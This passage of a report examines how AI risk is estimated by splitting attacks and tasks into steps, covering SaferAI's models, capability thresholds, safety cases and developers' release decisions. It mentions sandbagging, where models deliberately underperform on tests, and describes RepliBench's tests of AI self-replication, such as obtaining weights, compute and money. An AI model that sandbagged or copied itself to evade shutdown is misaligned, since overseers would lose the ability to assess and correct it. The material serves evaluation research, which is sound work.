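Tversky and Koehler (1994) explain such results in *Support Theory* by proposing that people judge a description of an event rather than the event itself. An event seems more likely when it is described in detail because the detail brings more possibilities to mind. When they asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%.

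*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) found that people seem to start by giving every category on a list the same probability, then adjust too little, which is another reason their estimates depend on how the list is divided. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even leading specialists in decision analysis showed some.

Suppose an expert assigns probabilities to three bands of possible damage from an attack and believes that the top band has a 10% chance. If the expert's answer falls halfway between that belief and an equal share for each band (33%), it will be 22%. Splitting the top band into three makes five bands, so the equal share for the same range of damage rises to 60% and the expert's answer rises to 35%. SaferAI avoids this particular problem by asking for a best guess and a range instead of probabilities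 for bands.

Missing branches are harder to avoid when the estimate comes from expert judgements of each step. Experts who receive a finished diagram of an attack are likely to underestimate whatever it leaves out, such as an unfamiliar way in. SaferAI also worries that experts who review a finished baseline will stay too close to its numbers, and suggests that several experts build their own models before they try to agree.

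### Splitting a chain of required steps

With a chain of required steps, the same reluctance to give extreme answers lowers the overall estimate. Suppose an attack has six necessary steps, each with a true chance of 90%. The chance of completing all six is 53%. An expert who finds 90% overconfident and says 80% each time will get 26%, about half the true figure. Now suppose there are six independent ways to carry out an attack, each with a true chance of 2%. The chance that at least one works is 11%. An expert who is equally reluctant to go as low as 2% and says 5% each time will get 26%, more than double the true figure.

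Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls it the multiple-stage fallacy when people underestimate an outcome's probability by multiplying their estimates for a chain of stages. He argues that someone can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages and giving each a modest probability. People don't raise their estimates for later stages enough after assuming that the earlier ones have happened. They are also reluctant to call a stage nearly certain, and they overlook ways to reach the outcome without passing every stage.

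His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, which makes about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. One result can't show that 2% was wrong, but the method was questionable because a candidate who survives the early stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his later chances should be higher. With conditional chances of 50%, 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, the overall chance is about 20%.

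Erik Jenner raised a similar objection on the Effective Altruism Forum to an analysis that surveyed people about each step towards an AI catastrophe. He expected some respondents to stay close to 50% because anything else felt overconfident, and others to not fully assume that the earlier steps had happened, even when told to. In that analysis, a few low answers could greatly lower the overall result. He added that a survey built around many alternative routes to catastrophe would probably give much higher figures, and that these would be just as unreliable.

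The effect of a few low answers depends on how the analyst averages. If one respondent's answers multiply to 40% and another's to 0.4%, the ordinary average is 20%, but the geometric mean is 4%. SaferAI's sampling corresponds to the ordinary average, so a single sceptic can't lower its total this much, though a single pessimist can raise it.

The usual defence of estimating risk step by step is that people also make the opposite mistake, overestimating the probability of a whole story when they judge it at once. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability,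 although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A vivid account of an AI-assisted attack could mislead an expert in the same way, and going through the steps would show how many things have to go right for the attacker.

The fallacy is therefore a reason to check a chain, not to reject all chains. SaferAI's rules address part of the objection by excluding optional steps and asking for conditional probabilities, though no rule can ensure that experts condition properly. The team also doesn't ask experts about factors with a baseline probability of at least 85%. This saves time and spares the experts some questions about near-certainties, but the estimate then omits any benefit from AI on those steps.

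Splitting an attack into many steps can make it look too unlikely and still make AI's contribution to it look too large. If experts feel that AI must help at least a little with everything and raise each of ten factors by 10%, the expected damage rises 2.6-fold. Perhaps few of them would have chosen that figure if asked about the total directly. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, gains on separate tasks didn't carry over to the whole sequence, which is a reason for caution about combining estimates this way.

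### Asking for the total instead

SaferAI summarised its method in an online post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. A commenter named Fabien thought cybersecurity experts would do better if the team described a new AI system in detail and asked them directly for the median annual damage, instead of splitting the estimate into steps. The experts could still explain their reasoning, with a model if they liked.

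His main argument was that a fixed model leaves out considerations that could each greatly change the answer. A very profitable attack attracts more attackers. Heavy losses make companies spend more on defence, and attackers run out of easy targets. Governments might step in, and defenders can use the same AI systems to find their own weaknesses first. An expert estimating the total can allow for all of this, but an expert estimating the success rate of a single step can't include it in that number.

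Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replied that, in the team's workshops, experts found narrow questions easier to think about and agreed on them more readily. A model also shows where the risk comes from, which helps people decide what to defend and what to test. Experts who estimate only the total risk may be imagining quite different attacks. He agreed that fixed conditions were probably the biggest weakness of the current models, but wasn't confident that direct estimates would handle changing conditions any better.

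Such connections can change the expected damage considerably. Suppose there are either 100 or 500 successful attacks a year, each costing either $1 million or $5 million, with equal chances. If the two factors are independent, the expected damage is 300 × $3 million, or $900 million. If costly attacks attract more attackers, so that the high values occur together, it is $1.3 billion. If frequent attacks lead to better defences, so that 500 attacks cost $1 million each and 100 cost $5 million each, it is $500 million. Fabien's point about profit therefore implies a higher estimate and the point about defence a lower one, but SaferAI's method would give $900 million in all three cases.

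Kryś said the team could add such connections with copulas, formulas that link the distributions of separate quantities. But experts would have to estimate the strength of each connection, and poor estimates might do more harm than leaving the connections out.

Fabien was unimpressed that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. He argued that if they agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the risk model, and that the organisers have hidden this disagreement by choosing the model themselves. Kryś answered that the experts might only have pictured different scenarios when estimating the total. Both explanations could apply to the same group. Agreement on the steps is weak evidence for the total unless the experts also accept how the model combines the steps, which SaferAI could ask them.

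Splitting doesn't always find the source of a disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a group of specialists who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics, mainly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best questions to close the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. These questions were about future events rather than steps in a model, and the subject is much broader than ransomware, but the example shows that two groups can disagree greatly without any single narrow question accounting for much of the difference.

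For evidence that splitting improves estimates, Kryś pointed to a standard textbook, *Uncertain Judgments*, which cites three older studies. He cautioned that they might not apply to SaferAI's kind of model, and for at least one of them that caution seems right. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, studied a method in which people judge an event separately under different background conditions and then take a weighted average:

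P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

Random errors partly cancel when estimates are averaged but build up when they are multiplied. Suppose someone makes four estimates of similar size, each with an independent random error of 20%. If the estimates are for equally weighted cases with known weights, their average has an error of about 10%. If they are for four steps in a chain, their product has an error of about 40%. Evidence that splitting a question into cases improves estimates therefore provides little support for splitting it into steps.

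No experiment supports Fabien's view either. His case for direct estimates is strongest when experts know the AI system well and have seen similar attacks, because they can draw on experience that no risk model includes. SaferAI's method is more useful when the attack combines specialities that no one person knows well, or when a reviewer needs to see why the estimate is high.

Kryś said that SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find unrealistic parts of its models, but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts. Experts who gave both kinds would remember their first answers when giving the second, so it would be better to assign each expert at random to one method. If the two groups' estimates differed, the team would need an outcome it could check later, such as a year's ransomware losses among small firms, to tell which was right.

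## Drawing a release decision from subtask results

Developers usually base release decisions on capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of abilities that call for stronger safeguards or a delay once a model has them. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer has to infer from separate test results whether it can do the whole task. If the model fails at something the task requires, the developer can try to argue that it can't do the task. But passing every part doesn't establish that the model can do the whole task, even when every test result is correct.

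### Ruling a task out

The argument for ruling out a task has four premises:

1. The agent fails a subtask.
2. The subtask is necessary.
3. No person or tool can supply the missing result.
4. The test drew out the agent's full ability.

If all four are true, the agent can't complete the task, however well it does on everything else. A single well-chosen subtask can be enough to show this, and the evaluator doesn't need a rule for combining subtask results.

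"Fails" has to mean that the agent succeeds so rarely that repeated attempts won't help. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes plotting success rates against task difficulty and setting the model's capability level at the difficulty where the rate drops to a preset value, such as 10%. Suppose a model solves 95%, 60%, 25%, 12% and 4% of the challenges at difficulty levels 1 to 5. Its capability level is just over 4 if the preset rate is 10%, but just over 2 if the rate is 50%. Even at the 10% rate, a task that the model completes 9% of the time counts as beyond it, although an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once 61% of the time. The preset rate should therefore depend on how many attempts an attacker could make. Even a model that scores zero may have a success rate above zero.

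The necessity premise is harder to satisfy when several routes lead to the same harm. Irregular treats each route as a separate set of required abilities and counts a model as a risk if it has every ability in any one set. Suppose an attacker can enter a company's network by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw, and then has to spread through it. A model that can't exploit flaws may still get in by phishing, but one that can't spread through the network fails on both routes, so spreading is the more useful subtask to test.

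Whether someone else can supply the missing result depends on the threat. A bank's identity check might stop an agent acting alone from opening an account, but a human accomplice could open it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* also shows that models judged safe individually may still be misused in combination.

The last premise is that the test drew out everything the agent can do. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best agent software from outside developers in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40% compared with a basic setup. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models can do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging and found none, though its monitoring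 could have missed some cases.

Dangerous-capability tests are better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by treating the highest level of danger that the tests detect as a lower bound on the true level. If a model's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

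exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

where r(u) measures how sensitive the tests are at level u. If the sensitivity is 1 throughout and the model is two levels above the threshold, the tests miss it 14% of the time. If the developer has no tests for the higher of those two levels, they miss it 37% of the time. A developer that tests only around the threshold therefore gives up some chances to catch a model that is well past it. The calculation assumes that dangers can be ranked on a single scale, which is doubtful when a task combines very different skills.

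### Why passing every part is not enough

The opposite argument has just one premise, that the agent passes every subtask. This argument can fail in all the ways earlier sections described: the list of subtasks may omit a step or the work of joining steps, the agent may have started each subtask from a helpful prepared state, and the subtasks may have to share limited time in a complete run.

AISI tested whether models could design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering. The models could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases, even when the instructions didn't specify the sequences or where to look. But they struggled to produce a complete design, making errors such as putting the sequences in the wrong order.

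Suppose none of those problems arises, so the list is complete and the measured rates hold in real use. Even then, the pass rates don't determine how often the agent completes the task. If the agent passes each of k subtasks with probability p, its end-to-end success rate can be as high as p, when the same runs fail everywhere, or as low as 1 − k(1 − p), when every failure falls in a different run. (If that figure is negative, the lowest possible rate is zero.)

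| Pass rate on every subtask | Possible rate for 4 subtasks | Possible rate for 10 subtasks | Possible rate for 32 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% to 60% | 0% to 60% | 0% to 60% |
| 80% | 20% to 80% | 0% to 80% | 0% to 80% |
| 95% | 80% to 95% | 50% to 95% | 0% to 95% |
| 99% | 96% to 99% | 90% to 99% | 68% to 99% |

If an agent passes a subtask 60% of the time and the evaluator counts that as a pass, the evaluator can conclude only that the agent will fail the whole task at least 40% of the time. Near-perfect scores on a short list of subtasks support a much stronger conclusion, but only under the generous assumptions above. A few successful runs of the whole task would be better evidence.

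A cautious developer can apply safeguards without proving that the model can do the whole task. In 2025 Anthropic ran separate biological tests on Claude Opus 4, including an uplift trial, virology tasks and knowledge questions. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards are meant to guard against, so it released the model with those safeguards.

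Safeguards can be worth adding even when the model probably lacks the capability. In the earlier hypothetical case, AI help raised the expected damage by $20 million a year. If safeguards would prevent 80% of that increase and cost $3 million a year, they are worth the cost if the chance that the model can provide the help is above 19%.

### A safety case built on inability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't capable enough, even without safeguards. The argument goes from a broad claim to specific test results:

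1. The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. It can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks it relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.
2. It divides conventional attacks into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It tests at least the easiest ones, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
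3. For each risk model, it chooses proxy tasks, which are tasks it can actually run and on which performance is correlated with the dangerous ability. It also sets a threshold score.
4. It shows that the model stayed below the threshold and that the test drew out the model's full ability.

In the worked example, the attacker is a technical person without security expertise who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The model must not bring this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

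The choice of proxy tasks matters most in the third step, where the developer replaces a claim about attacks on real infrastructure with a claim about puzzles. Goemans and colleagues require evidence, such as expert opinion or experiments with people of known skill, that failing the puzzles means the risk model is of no concern. A correlation between performance on the puzzles and on the real work isn't enough, because a model could fail puzzles that are harder than the real work and still help an attacker. Proxy tasks must be no harder than the real ones if the developer wants to rule out a capability, and no easier if it wants to show that the model has it.

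A low score on the proxy tasks is stronger evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability if a model with that ability would probably have passed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has the ability, and 10% of models without it would score above the threshold. A score below the threshold lowers the chance to about 5% if 90% of models with the ability would score above it, but only to 16% if 60% would.

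Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of failing any one set of challenges, and a developer can choose among ten independent sets, the model has a 65% chance of failing at least one. Reporting only a failed set would make the model look safe.

They also warn that scores on separate tasks may not reflect how abilities interact. Suppose an unaided non-expert succeeds at 20% of the finding tasks and 20% of the exploiting tasks, an apprentice succeeds at 50% of each, and a non-expert with the model succeeds at 40% of each. The non-expert with the model is still below the apprentice threshold on both sets. But if an attack requires both stages and their success rates are independent, the model raises the non-expert's chance of completing it from 4% to 16%, a fourfold uplift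 that would not count as cause for concern under that threshold.

The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the four premises for ruling out a task, given the others, it can be 66% sure that all four are true. The conclusion is at least that likely, since the task may be out of reach for some other reason.

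A second failed subtask adds less than a fully independent argument would, because both arguments depend on the test having drawn out the model's full ability. If their other premises are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the two arguments is sound. More failed subtasks can't raise that chance above 90%.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which a model is safe because it stays below a set of capability "red lines". It does not claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-term systems. The template has also become harder to use for the strongest models. The paper suggests using Cybench tasks to test whether a model can find flaws, but these models now solve most of them, so the results can no longer rule out that ability.

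### RepliBench and self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself across the internet might be hard to shut down. AISI divides this ability into parts and tests them with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computing power and the money to pay for it, installing the copy, and keeping it running. In some tasks, the agent has to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud company.

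According to AISI's report, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI nevertheless judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real-world conditions. To do so, a model would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected, and the evaluations tested simplified versions of those actions. The five best models were good at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to install a copy of themselves and keep it running.

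AISI was right not to treat the 60% as a chance of self-replication. An average of 60% over four stages could come from 60% at each stage, which multiplies to 13%, or from 100%, 100%, 40% and 0%, which multiplies to zero. AISI's results by stage suggest an uneven pattern, though one less extreme than the second. The 60% figure also covers only 11 of the 20 evaluations.

Because the tasks were easier than the real actions, the poor results on later stages are stronger evidence than the good results on early ones. A model that can't keep a copy running in a simplified test will probably struggle on the real internet, but a model that can buy computing power in a test might still fail to buy it from a real cloud company. However, a model that struggles at a stage may sometimes pass it, and a person could help with the stages it finds difficult. The evidence therefore supports AISI's "unlikely",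 but doesn't rule out self-replication.

Evidence that a model fails a hard stage also goes out of date quickly. The rise in the average success rate from under 5% to over 60% multiplied the odds of success by at least 28. If the odds of passing a late stage rose by the same factor, a 10% pass rate would become 76%. The hardest stages may not improve as fast as the average did, but a developer that relied on models failing one of them would have to test that stage again for each new model.

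### How developers decide

Developers publish safety frameworks that describe their thresholds and what they will do when a model crosses one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The scores cover what companies wrote, not what they did, but outsiders have little chance of checking whether test results met a vague threshold.

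When a model passes nearly every test, its developer may have to rely on other evidence to judge the risk, as Anthropic did. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk from automating research, because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work could no longer support that claim, because the models were scoring close to the maximum. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Employees who use a model every day can see how it handles whole projects, which separate tests may miss. But the survey was small, and the respondents work for the company whose model they were judging.

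By September, Anthropic was also measuring the overall result. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model remained far from replacing the company's researchers and engineers, and that internal measures didn't show AI doubling the pace of development for a sustained period. Measuring the harm-relevant outcome directly avoids the problem of combining subtask scores, but it is hard to work out how much of any acceleration AI caused.

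Anthropic wrote that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, tested it on five tasks, and asked whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. METR described the work as preliminary and not meant to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds. Its results can therefore support Anthropic's judgement, but they are not an independent check of the threshold decision.

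Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making novel ones. It treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and released the model with the expanded biological safeguards it had used for earlier models.

Anthropic based its CB-2 judgement partly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had judged, with some uncertainty, to be below the threshold. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier judgement. These weaknesses limited the model's ability to stand in for scarce human experts. The system card's executive summary gives these reasons, but no rule for how many weaknesses, or how severe, are enough to keep a model below the threshold.

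Anthropic used a simpler comparison for Claude Sonnet 5, judging it to be below a threshold because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. It also relied partly on comparison with Mythos 5 for Claude Opus 5. When one model does worse than another on every subtask, the mean, the minimum and the product all rank it lower, so the choice of combination rule doesn't affect the ranking. But the conclusion still depends on whether the judgement about the stronger model is right and whether the tests cover the abilities that matter.

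The reasoning is weaker when the new model is slightly better. If each of ten models in a row is 5% better than the last, every comparison shows only a small gain, but the tenth model is 63% better than the one the developer first assessed. Comparison offered even less reassurance on cyberattacks, because Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card. For that risk, Anthropic relied on its safeguards and on finding no sign that the model could develop novel ways to attack.

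The CB-2 judgement also depends on what counts as necessary. In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a review of an earlier system card, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to a change in the definition. Anthropic had previously asked whether a model could significantly help people trying to make novel weapons, but now asked whether it could do the work of scarce, world-leading experts. He argued that such expertise is only one of several barriers and that an attacker might not need an expert of that calibre.

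His objection matters most if attackers without such an expert have a small chance of success rather than none. Suppose a well-resourced group has to get past five barriers, one of which is the missing expertise, and has a 20% chance at each, given that it has passed the others. If AI doubles its chance at the other four, the group becomes 16 times as likely to succeed. If the group has no chance without the expert, AI's help makes no difference. Anthropic's narrower definition is therefore safe only if groups without the expert have almost no chance.

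The definition may already have affected a decision. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed CB-2, although it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the old wording, that might have been enough for the model to cross the threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research. Stelling and colleagues had criticised companies for revising their frameworks without recording the changes, which makes it hard to tell a reasonable update from a weaker commitment. A list of changes helps, but outsiders would learn more if the company also applied the old definitions to the new model's results and reported whether the decision would have been different.

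## Testing whether the conclusion depends on the decomposition

An evaluator can check a decomposition by analysing the same results another way and seeing whether the decision changes. Suppose an agent attempts a harmless stand-in for an attack 50 times, and the developer will add safeguards if the agent's end-to-end success rate is above 15%. The evaluator lists six milestones, and 45, 36, 27, 9, 6 and 6 runs pass them in order. Another four runs pass the first three, skip the fourth and still reach the end. In a separate test that starts from a prepared state, the agent passes the fourth milestone 60% of the time.

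| Reading of the record | Calculation | Result | Above 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of milestones passed in order | 129 of 300 | 43% | Yes, but it isn't a success rate |
| Strict success | 6 of 50 | 12% | No |
| Outcome success | 10 of 50 | 20% | Yes |
| Product, with the fourth rate from the prepared state | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.67 × 1 | 21.6% | Yes |

The 43% measures progress, so the developer shouldn't compare it with the threshold. The figure would still be 41% if no run had passed the last milestone.

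The 12% and the 20% come from the same runs and differ only in how the evaluator treats the four runs that skipped a milestone. An attacker wouldn't care about the skipped step, so the 20% is the right figure for this threshold. The 21.6% is close to the 20% by luck. It leaves out the shortcut, which makes it too low, and it uses a rate of 0.6 for the fourth milestone, which makes it too high because only 9 of the 27 runs that reached that milestone passed it.

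Fifty runs also leave a lot of sampling error. The 95% interval is about 5% to 24% for strict success and 10% to 34% for outcome success. Both include the 15% threshold, so the true rate could be above or below it under either definition of success.

### Changing the numbers and changing the structure

Parameter sensitivity is how much a result changes when the numbers change but the decomposition stays fixed. Structural sensitivity is how much it changes when the decomposition or the combination rule changes. Touzet and colleagues similarly distinguish estimation error, which comes from a limited sample and shrinks with more data, from approximation error, which comes from using a simplified model and is not reduced by more data.

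In the 50-run record, the standard error of the strict success rate is 4.6 percentage points. With 5,000 runs it would be about 0.5 points, but the gap of roughly eight points between strict and outcome success would remain. An evaluator using strict grading would become more confident in a figure that was too low.

Three standard methods measure parameter sensitivity. In one-at-a-time variation, the analyst varies one input across its plausible range and holds the others fixed. For the strict product from the 50 runs, varying the fourth milestone's pass rate (9 of 27) across its 95% interval moves the estimate between 6% and 19%. Doing the same for the fifth (6 of 9) moves it between 5% and 17%, and for the first (45 of 50) only between 10% and 13%. The fourth and fifth milestones therefore need more runs. But this method doesn't capture the effect of several inputs being wrong together.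 If the fourth and fifth rates are both at the top of their intervals, the estimate is 27%.

The plausible range has to allow for differences between targets. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, the variance of an average pass rate is

(variance between targets + average variance from repeated runs on one target) / number of targets

Suppose an agent attempts a subtask five times on each of ten targets and passes half of the 50 runs. If all the targets are equally hard, the standard error of the pass rate is 7 percentage points. If the true pass rates on different targets have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 11 points. An analyst who treated the 50 runs as interchangeable would then test too narrow a range of pass rates.

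Variance-based indices, also called Sobol indices, let all the inputs vary at once. The first-order index for an input X is the share of the variance in the result Y that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of X:

S = Var(E[Y given X]) / Var(Y)

Suppose a risk model multiplies the number of attempts by the damage per attempt, and the two are independent. The standard deviation is half the mean for attempts and equal to the mean for damage. The first-order index is then 1/6 for attempts and 2/3 for damage. The remaining 1/6 of the variance comes from their interaction, because an error in one factor matters more when the other is high.

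Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, also divides up the interaction. The analyst averages how much of the variance each input explains over every order in which the inputs could become known. Damage explains 2/3 of the variance if the analyst learns it first and 5/6 if second, so its share is 3/4. Attempts get the other 1/4. Because the shares always add up to the whole, they are convenient for showing where a risk comes from. SaferAI's cyber models use Shapley values in this way.

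None of these methods tests the decomposition, because each starts from a fixed formula and varies only its inputs. The ranking of the inputs can even depend on how the analyst splits them. In the example, suppose the analyst replaces damage with the product of four independent, equally uncertain factors that together have the same mean and variance. The mean and variance of the risk don't change, but attempts go from the less important input to the most important one, with a Shapley share of 24% compared with about 19% for each of the four new factors.

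An analyst can treat the choice of decomposition as one more uncertain input. Suppose two candidate decompositions, one leading to a true answer of 12% and the other to 20%, are given equal weight. With 50 runs, the choice between them accounts for about 38% of the total variance and sampling error for the rest. With 500 runs, the choice accounts for 86%, which is a reason not to spend the whole budget on more runs. But the weights are a matter of judgement, and the calculation covers only the decompositions that somebody has thought of.

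### Merging and re-splitting subtasks

The cheapest structural test is to merge two neighbouring subtasks:

1. Pick a pair that includes a doubtful subtask, such as one that the agent often fails or might be able to avoid.
2. Score the pair as a single subtask, which the agent passes if it reaches the end of the second part by any route.
3. Recalculate the result and see whether it moves.

Of the 50 recorded runs, 27 pass the third milestone, and 10 of those reach the fifth. Merging the fourth and fifth milestones therefore gives a rate of 10/27 for the merged step, and the product for the whole task rises from 12% to 20%. It rises because some runs reach the fifth milestone without passing the fourth, so the fourth isn't necessary. Merging the first two milestones doesn't change the product.

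The evaluator has to score the runs again, because multiplying the old rates for the fourth and fifth milestones gives 9/27 × 6/9, or 6/27, which leaves the overall product at 12%.

If the original runs started subtasks from prepared states, a merge test needs new runs in which the agent does the first subtask and carries its own work into the second. Suppose the agent passes the two subtasks 80% and 50% of the time when tested separately. It should pass the merged subtask in about 20 of 50 runs. If it passes in only 10, the result is nearly three standard errors low, probably because the prepared state was too helpful or the agent has trouble using its own results.

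An evaluator can also re-split a subtask, dividing it into smaller parts to check where the failures occur. *Beyond End-to-End Success* includes a task in which an agent has to find a secret early on and use it later. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed four of five runs of a short version and two of five runs of a long one. The agent found the secret in all five long runs. In three of them, it failed at an extra stage that the short version didn't have, finding a route through the system. In the other two, it got through that stage and used the secret correctly. Without this breakdown, the lower completion rate on the long version could look like a memory problem. Ten runs are too few to say much about the model's memory, but they show that the two versions differed in more than length.

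Both tests start from the existing list of subtasks. If the evaluator misunderstood the task, rearranging the list may not reveal the mistake.

### Asking a second team

A team that has never seen the list may notice what its author missed. The best-known model for this kind of check is a psychology study, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018). In it, 29 teams used the same football records, covering 146,028 player-referee pairs, to test whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

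The teams estimated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a red card for dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their colleagues' ratings of the analyses each explained little of the spread.

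That study was about statistical choices rather than decompositions, but evaluators can copy its design:

1. Give the second team the end-to-end task, the actor and the definition of success, but not the first team's subtasks or results.
2. Have the second team write down its subtasks, starting states and combination rule before it sees any data.
3. Apply both decompositions to the same complete runs, or give each team the same budget for new ones.
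4. Compare the two decisions before the teams talk to each other, then swap one choice at a time to find out which one causes the difference.

The first step is included because teams can disagree simply by answering different questions. If one team assumes a novice and the other an expert, their estimates should differ. For the same reason, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) specified the exact quantity to estimate.

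Unlike the football analysts, evaluators can sometimes find out which team's estimate was closer to the right answer. If the agent succeeds often enough, they can compare the estimates with its success rate on complete runs.

The football project took about 20 months, which is far too long for a decision about a release. Bertran and colleagues used AI agents as analysts instead. They ran 4,946 analyses of three data sets, including the football records, and varied both the model and the instructions. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses as invalid, and those that passed still disagreed. The researchers told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for results that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set. Simply describing the hypothesis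 as plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect.

AI agents could write alternative decompositions just as cheaply, but the developer would have to publish the instructions it gave them, as Bertran and colleagues recommend for data analysis. Agents built on the same model may miss the same route, so fifty decompositions from one model provide much less evidence than fifty independent ones.

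Reviewing a finished analysis is a poor substitute for doing a second analysis. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) had AI agents with different personas analyse the same data, and the agents often reached opposite conclusions. But 86% of the reports passed an independent AI review of their methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. The paper proposes reporting an "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one.

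The same idea would work for decompositions. If a developer's estimate is 1%, and 2 of 40 independently written decompositions give 1% or less, the m-value is about 5%. That would be a good reason to ask the developer for an explanation, but it wouldn't prove the estimate wrong, because the developer may have noticed a necessary step that nearly everyone else missed.

### Running every defensible analysis

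An evaluator without a second team can list the reasonable alternatives and try them all. Silberzahn and colleagues recommend this to researchers who can't recruit many teams, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. The method is called multiverse analysis, and *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen and colleagues, 2016) gives the original example.

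Steegen and colleagues started with a published finding that fertility affects how religious women are, with different effects for single women and women in relationships. They listed five choices the original researchers had made when preparing the data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile and whether to count a woman dating one person as single. For each choice, they found other options that researchers had used or could reasonably have used. They then combined the options, leaving out combinations in which one option contradicted another, and got 120 versions of the first study's data.

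The original choices had produced a significant result (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 versions did. In a second study, 88 of 210 versions were significant, and many of the differences depended on how the analyst classified relationships. The questionnaire had offered the answer "dating or involved with only one partner", which could fit either relationship group. A clearer question would have removed the need to choose a classification and cut the number of versions in the first study from 120 to 40. An evaluator could use a multiverse in the same way to find which part of a test most needs a better design.

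The 50-run record has a small multiverse of its own, with two choices and four results.

| How the evaluator treats a skipped milestone | Fourth rate from complete runs | Fourth rate from a prepared state |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 12% | 21.6% |
| As acceptable | 20% | 26.4% |

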